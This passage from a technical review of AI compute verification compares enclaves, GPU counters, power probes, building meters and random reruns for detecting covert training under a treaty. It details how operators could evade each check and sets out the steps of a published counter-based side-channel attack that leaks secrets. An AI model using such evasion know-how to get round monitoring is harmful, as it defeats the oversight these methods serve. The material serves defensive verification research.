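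The probe also needs protection. Someone could move it to another cable or replay a recording in place of its signal. A sealed enclosure and a signed connection would guard against this, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not need either in a cooperative laboratory. The verifier also has to check that the cable carries all the relevant power. Kimpson's probe, for example, missed the current that the GPU draws through its PCIe slot.

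### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low. Suppose that 100 of the data centre's 10,000 GPUs are secretly training and the verifier classifies one 30-second window from each, with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report:

- Training correctly flagged: 100 × 98.9% ≈ 99 GPUs
- Honest work wrongly flagged: 9,900 × 3.06% ≈ 303 GPUs

If 100 GPUs are training, only about one in four flagged GPUs is among them. If ten are training, the share falls to one in 32. The classifier detects training under the hardest disguise 42.6% of the time, so if all 100 GPUs used that disguise, about 43 of some 346 alarms would be correct.

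A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so if all 10,000 GPUs ran only permitted work, the classifier would raise about 880,000 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a day would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 29 million. Rahman and Tajdari had 26,496 windows, far too few to measure such a rate.

A verifier could wait for several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms would be about 0.003%. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a permitted job that resembles training will keep resembling it, as honest prefill did in Kimpson's test. The remedy is to add such a job to the classifier's examples, but the verifier must first establish that the job is permitted. Combining evidence from many GPUs should help more, since a large training run makes them all follow the same rhythm, but neither study tested this on a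 large cluster.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but almost all of that time was idle and only 28 minutes was decode. It raised no alarms during decode, but in so short a sample the true rate could still be 6.3 an hour per GPU, or 63,000 an hour for the whole data centre.

### One meter for the whole building

A meter on the building's supply would avoid the need for 10,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests whether such a meter could pick out the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The rhythm drifts as the hardware warms up or individual GPUs slow down, so the method splits the signal into 16-second frames and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter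 must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

Of eight disguises, only large variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. The most effective form hid 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still exposed 87% of the runs. In a small experiment with real training, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

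Other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector, including power controllers and servers that process prompts in batches. A large battery between the GPUs and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and a data centre might install one simply to help the electricity grid. The simulated training run made up most of the AI load, though its share fell to a fifth in the most diluted case. It is unknown whether the method could detect a run that used 1% of the building's power.

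### How much computing the power reading leaves open

For compute accounting, the verifier needs an amount as well as a type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden computing could fit behind a given energy reading if the operator's declared work really ran. The energy of one operation depends on the number format and even on the values being multiplied. An operator can run the declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. As a fraction of the GPU's capacity, the hidden work is at most the smaller of

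(h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP/F) / r_hidden  and  (1 − h) × γ

The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by time. Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation can take, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can take. ΔP is the uncertainty in the GPU's background power, F is the GPU's peak speed in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster it runs in the hidden format.

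On an A100, declared operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the least energy-intensive hidden operations took 0.51. With ΔP at 41.2 watts, F at 312 trillion operations a second and γ at 2, the worst case is at h = 0.42, where both expressions equal about 1.16. The reading therefore could not rule out hidden work amounting to 116% of what the GPU can do in the declared format.

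That is a ceiling, because there may be no real schedule that combines all the worst values. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. The ceiling falls to 7.1% if the verifier can rerun the declared work, knows the GPU's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work uses at least as much energy as the language-model layers the team measured. It falls to 5.9% if the verifier can also assume that the GPU is working throughout, which rules out the low background power of a cold GPU. No method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use. Even 5.9% is about 20 times the 0.3% of capacity that the verifier of the 10,000-GPU data centre can leave unexplained.

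## Comparing and combining enclaves with telemetry

No single method described so far can account for 99.7% of the computing in the 10,000-GPU data centre. But the methods fail in different ways, so a verifier can use one where another fails.

| | Attestation | Built-in counters | Timed challenges | Verifier-owned probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Which firmware and software the machine started with | How busy the GPU is and, with a classifier, whether the work looks like training | Whether the GPU has spare capacity or still holds given data | How the GPU's current varies and, with a classifier, whether the work looks like training |
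| Whom the verifier must trust | The makers of the CPU and GPU, and whoever guards the machine | The GPU maker, and whoever controls the driver | Nobody on site, provided the operator has no spare GPUs | Whoever installs and guards the probe |
| Access it needs | A network connection | Software on the host or in the enclave | A network connection, and part of the GPU's memory or computing time | The GPU's supply cable, and probably permanent staff on site |
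| Does it work on installed GPUs? | On the H100 and later, with a suitable CPU | Yes, but without protection against forgery | Probably; tested on the T4 and H100 | Yes; tested on the H200 |
| What it reveals about the user's work | Hashes of software and perhaps of models | Load and memory use, or much more if the counters are detailed | Rough load during each challenge | Possibly the model's design, its weights or users' text |
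| How it fails | An operator with a stolen key forges reports, or trains on a machine that never attests | The operator forges or replays readings | A spare GPU answers, or the hidden job pauses or fits in the remaining memory | The operator reshapes the work or tampers with the probe |

The choice usually depends first on what the verifier can trust (see the row on trust). Only attestation identifies the program, and Baker and colleagues say that on-chip security features give the clearest view of the chip's work, because every other method has to infer that work from outside. A verifier who trusts the chip makers and can keep attackers away from the machines should therefore start with these features. There is reason for caution, though, since Baker and colleagues cite a count by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

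A verifier without that trust can choose between a probe and timed challenges based on the access it has. A probe requires entry to the building, whereas timed challenges need only a network connection and the operator's agreement to run them.

The row on installed GPUs matters when hardware turns out to be faulty, because a flaw in a chip's circuits usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, whereas a faulty probe is cheap to replace. Covering every data-centre GPU would still take millions of probes, so Baker and colleagues suggest using one sensor per server rack where the verifier can accept larger errors.

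Attestation also fails more abruptly than the other methods. An operator with a stolen key can produce a flawless report, while an operator who disguises training to evade a probe loses speed and still risks detection. Attestation is therefore best combined with a method that a stolen key doesn't affect. Built-in counters read inside an enclave are a poor choice because they depend on the same firmware and keys.

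### How a usage record can leak secrets

The more a record reveals about the work, the more it may reveal about the user's data. Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, in *CounterSEVeillance*, demonstrated this on CPUs with AMD's SEV-SNP. These CPUs count events such as completed instructions and branches, the points where a program continues in one of two ways depending on some value. The hypervisor could read 228 kinds of event while a confidential virtual machine was running. The attack worked as follows:

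1. The hypervisor sets a timer to interrupt the virtual machine after a single instruction.
2. It reads the counters, lets the next instruction run, and reads them again.
3. The attacker compares the readings with the program's known code to work out which way each branch went.
4. If a branch depends on a secret, its direction reveals part of that secret.

The researchers extracted secrets without breaking the memory encryption. They recovered a 4,096-bit RSA key from one signing operation in under eight minutes, and succeeded with all ten keys they tried. In another test, they needed 31 guesses on average to find a six-digit one-time password, compared with about half a million without the attack.

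AMD had argued that counters reveal only which code is running, and that the code is usually not secret. Hiding the counters would stop the leak. Intel's TDX does this by swapping them out whenever the virtual machine stops, and AMD planned to do the same. But hiding them also takes them away from cloud providers, which Gast and colleagues point out use such counters for billing, load balancing, and catching customers who mine cryptocurrency against the rules. NVIDIA made the same tradeoff when it disabled the GPU's performance counters in confidential computing mode.

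The attack needs a reading after every instruction, so it doesn't carry over to coarse GPU readings. At a clock speed of 2 GHz, a once-a-second reading covers two billion cycles and can't show which way a single branch went. Rahman and Tajdari therefore describe their nine readings as privacy-preserving, but someone could still get an idea of a model's size from memory use alone, and a competitor could tell from utilisation how busy a service is. Gast and colleagues also cite an earlier attack that used software power readings to infer which instructions an SEV-SNP machine ran and, in some cases, some information about the data.

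Processing the readings inside an enclave would expose less than giving them to the verifier. Nine readings taken every second for thirty seconds make 270 numbers, which an attested classifier could reduce to a single verdict. The operator could check that nothing else left the enclave. The verifier would need the raw readings to investigate an alarm, so the parties would have to agree beforehand when the enclave may release them.

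A probe collects far more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier attacks that used physical side channels to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. Kulp co-wrote one of the text-reconstruction studies, which looked at mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks reveals almost as much as the text itself.

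The probe's classifier works almost as well at a much lower sampling rate, so the verifier could filter out the fastest changes. That would presumably remove some secrets, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test how many would remain.

The time a GPU takes to answer a timed challenge leaks information about its workload. Monfared and colleagues suggest hiding this information with padding, random delays or noise, but these would also hide undeclared work from the verifier. A better approach would be to have an enclave time the answers and release only a pass or a fail.

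### An enclave beside an untrusted GPU

That arrangement is the second of Monfared and colleagues' four settings. As in SAGE, an enclave on the host times the GPU's answers from close by, and the GPU needs no enclave of its own.

The enclave needs a clock that the host cannot change. AMD's SecureTSC provides one, and Gast and colleagues propose using it to detect the constant interruptions their attack requires. It would also help the enclave time a GPU's answers to challenges. If the host paused the enclave while a GPU was answering, the clock would keep running and the answer would appear later than it was, so the pause would only hurt the operator.

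The enclave still can't identify which GPU responded, because the host controls the connection between them. A forged CPU report would also defeat this timer, as it would SAGE's. The combination therefore helps against an operator who attacks only through software.

A classifier in the enclave would still need readings that the host cannot alter in transit, and older GPUs have no protected connection to carry them. For those GPUs, an enclave is better suited to running a timer than a classifier.

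Telemetry can also help attestation by covering the time between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest requesting attestation at random moments with a short deadline, and using electricity meters to show that a machine has been running continuously. A meter that only has to detect restarts could sample slowly and would reveal little about the workload. Such a meter would need testing, since a GPU may draw current throughout a reset.

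### Counters and a probe that check each other

A probe, like the wall-socket meter that Rahman and Tajdari used, could help expose replayed counters. This is hard with the equipment tested so far, because Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles a second. The built-in power reading updates some tens of times a second at most, so the two instruments have almost no frequency range in common. A direct comparison would require a sensor that also measures steady current.

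Signed counters would in turn improve the probe's evidence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated that a verifier could lower the ceiling on hidden work to 7.1% of a GPU's capacity, but only if it knows the clock speed, among other things. Clock speed is one of the nine built-in readings, so a trustworthy counter would supply it. Baker and colleagues mention the GPU's electromagnetic emissions as another possible source.

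With that much uncertainty, combining enclaves with telemetry could detect an operator who gives a large share of each GPU to hidden work, but not one who gives it only 1%.

### Rerunning jobs at random

Reruns test whether the log is true, without relying on the signatures in it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a way to keep the evidence for them outside the operator's control:

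1. Devices on every cable into and out of the data centre compute hashes of the traffic. The verifier keeps the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching data to a separate, guarded facility.
4. The facility checks the data against the hashes and reruns the job. The verifier learns the result but doesn't see the data.

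Each side can use processors that the other distrusts. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave.

If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of records, regardless of how many records there are. The verifier of the 10,000-GPU data centre is concerned with falsification of 0.3% of records, which about 1,000 checks would catch with 95% confidence. If the jobs average ten seconds on one GPU, rerunning those 1,000 jobs takes less than three GPU-hours.

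This counts records, but compute accounting has to measure GPU time. An operator could put all its false claims into a few very long jobs, which the verifier would probably miss if every job were equally likely to be checked. The verifier should therefore choose jobs with probability proportional to the GPU time they claim.

The operator could also overstate every job by 1%. No single entry would look false, because run times vary by more than that, yet the operator would gain 240,000 GPU-hours over 100 days. Averaging many reruns would help detect this. If individual run times varied by 5%, the mean of 1,000 reruns would have a standard error of about 0.16%. But the facility would need GPUs and software that perform exactly like the operator's, or the error in the comparison would exceed the 1% in dispute.

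Reruns don't always reproduce an output exactly, because of rounding differences and the random sampling used in language models. Any tolerance the verifier allows for these mismatches gives the operator some room to hide data in the outputs.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their taps stop an operator from sending the results of hidden work out of the building, but don't directly stop the work itself. An operator who trained a model and used it on site could escape them. A verifier who relies on the taps also has a reason to limit telemetry, because GPU temperatures and fan speeds are hard to verify and an operator could encode secrets in them. If 10,000 GPUs each export nine readings a second for the operator's maintenance staff, and each reading contains four bits that nobody can predict, the stream could carry 3.9 gigabytes a day, enough to smuggle out a 15-gigabyte model in four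 days. Processing the readings on site and exporting only verdicts would remove most of this capacity.

### Where the combinations fit among the six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features on the chip, two use external devices (network taps and analogue sensors), and three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete layer has to verify the declared work, account for known data centres, and find hidden ones, so most of the methods in the table are only parts of a layer.

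Attestation and built-in counters belong to the on-chip layer, so an enclave that reads signed counters may be useful but doesn't add a second independent check. A current probe belongs to the analogue-sensor layer. Baker and colleagues pair such sensors with partial reruns, using the reruns to check the declared jobs and the sensors to look for computing that those jobs don't explain. The hashes of network traffic come from the network-tap layer. Baker and colleagues also discuss memory checks in connection with network taps, although Monfared and colleagues' residency test doesn't need a tap.

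An attested log combined with a probe and reruns therefore draws on two layers, and network hashes would add a third. Neither combination finds a hidden data centre, so the layers that rely on people are still needed. Baker and colleagues expect that on-chip and external devices will be possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. How well the programmes and interviews work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

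### One GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory

The operator declares that an H100 in the inference-only data centre holds only model M, which occupies 15 gigabytes, and runs only inference. The verifier puts a 60-gigabyte challenge block in the GPU's memory, which leaves five gigabytes for working data. An attested log, a probe and random reruns cover the same GPU. The table assumes that the attestation keys are safe and that the verifier checks often enough to notice a reset.

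| What the operator really does | Attested log | Residency test | Probe and classifier | Random reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a 48 GB model alongside M | Detects | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Replaces M with another 15 GB model | Detects, if it hashes the weights | Misses | Probably misses | Detects, if the other model's outputs are in the log |
| Trains a small add-on to M (LoRA) between requests | Detects | Misses, if the job fits in 5 GB | Usually detects | Misses |
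| Stops serving M and trains all of it across eight GPUs | Detects | Misses | Probably detects | Misses, if the log lists the GPUs as idle |
| Logs ten hours for six hours of inference, then runs other inference | Detects, if the enclave measures the time | Misses | Misses | Detects, if the facility times the rerun |
| Trains on an unregistered GPU in the same server | Misses | Misses | Misses, unless it covers that GPU's cable | Misses |

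In the first case, the two models and the block would need 123 gigabytes, so part of a model or of the block has to leave the GPU's memory. If part of the block leaves, the next answer comes late.

The fourth case is less obvious. At two bytes per parameter, M has 7.5 billion parameters. Training all of them takes about 16 bytes each, or 120 gigabytes, which is too much for one GPU. But eight GPUs that don't hold M have 20 gigabytes each outside their blocks, or 160 gigabytes together, so the training fits and every block stays in place.

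Scher and Thiergart suggest containing such sharing by dividing GPUs into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the updates that training exchanges. With 20 gigabytes of free memory per GPU, a group could train a model of at most 160 billion parameters. At 40% of rated speed, the group would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 226 days, so this limit alone would not prevent a violation.

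If the operator steals the attestation keys, the results in the first column no longer hold. Detecting each of the first five violations then depends on a single other method, which varies by violation. This is the main argument for using several methods. None of them detects the sixth violation, but inspecting the server and counting its GPUs does.

The main burden on an honest user is the lost memory. A language model stores data about each conversation while it generates text. A model of this size with a common design stores about 0.13 megabytes per token, or a quarter of a gigabyte for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. With 65 gigabytes free, the GPU could handle about 250 such conversations at once. With five, it could handle at most 19. Serving many users together makes efficient use of each pass through the weights, so the operator would need several times as many GPUs for the same service.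 Monfared and colleagues' finding that the residency test barely slows a model doesn't include this loss. Confidential computing slows well-tuned inference software by a few per cent, and the probe puts no load on the GPU.

The verifier could improve the test with less overhead by challenging the declared weights as well as the block. Gloria Z suggests residency tests on a model's weights to detect whether an operator has swapped the model. The weights are already in memory, so testing them takes no extra space, and the verifier could account for 75 of the 80 gigabytes. The test would then detect the second and fourth violations too. Someone, perhaps the facility that does the reruns, would need a copy of M to compute the right answers. For GPUs that the operator declares idle, the verifier could fill nearly all the memory without affecting users.

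### What a cloud provider and a treaty verifier need

A cloud provider has the easier task because it can trust its own meters and knows from its billing records how many GPU-hours each customer used. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of rated speed, so no customer could hide one from those records. The provider mainly needs to learn what the GPUs were used for. For ordinary customers, it can easily do so with built-in counters. For those in confidential computing mode, it could use rack-level power meters or require an attested monitor that reports only a verdict.

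Providers have reason to avoid false alarms, because each one may accuse a paying customer. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a workload is training, so its user can choose the threshold for an alarm. They expect a provider to set it high, and a regulator looking for secret training to set it low and accept more false alarms. A provider also has little reason to fill memory it could rent out with a 60-gigabyte challenge block.

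A treaty verifier's adversary may be a state. Gloria Z notes that companies gain little commercially from defending against states, so the verifier cannot assume that a commercial enclave is strong enough. It needs evidence from devices that neither the operator nor any single vendor controls. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, open designs and take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

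The verifier could set sensitive alarms if the first response to each alarm were modest. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and only later more intrusive checks or a temporary halt. In the inference-only data centre, an alarm from a probe could prompt reruns of that GPU's logged jobs before anyone alleged a violation.

External devices suit the early years of an agreement best, when a small undeclared share of computing is not yet a major concern. Each year, developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability and the total supply grows, so the same percentage error could let a developer train a more capable hidden model.
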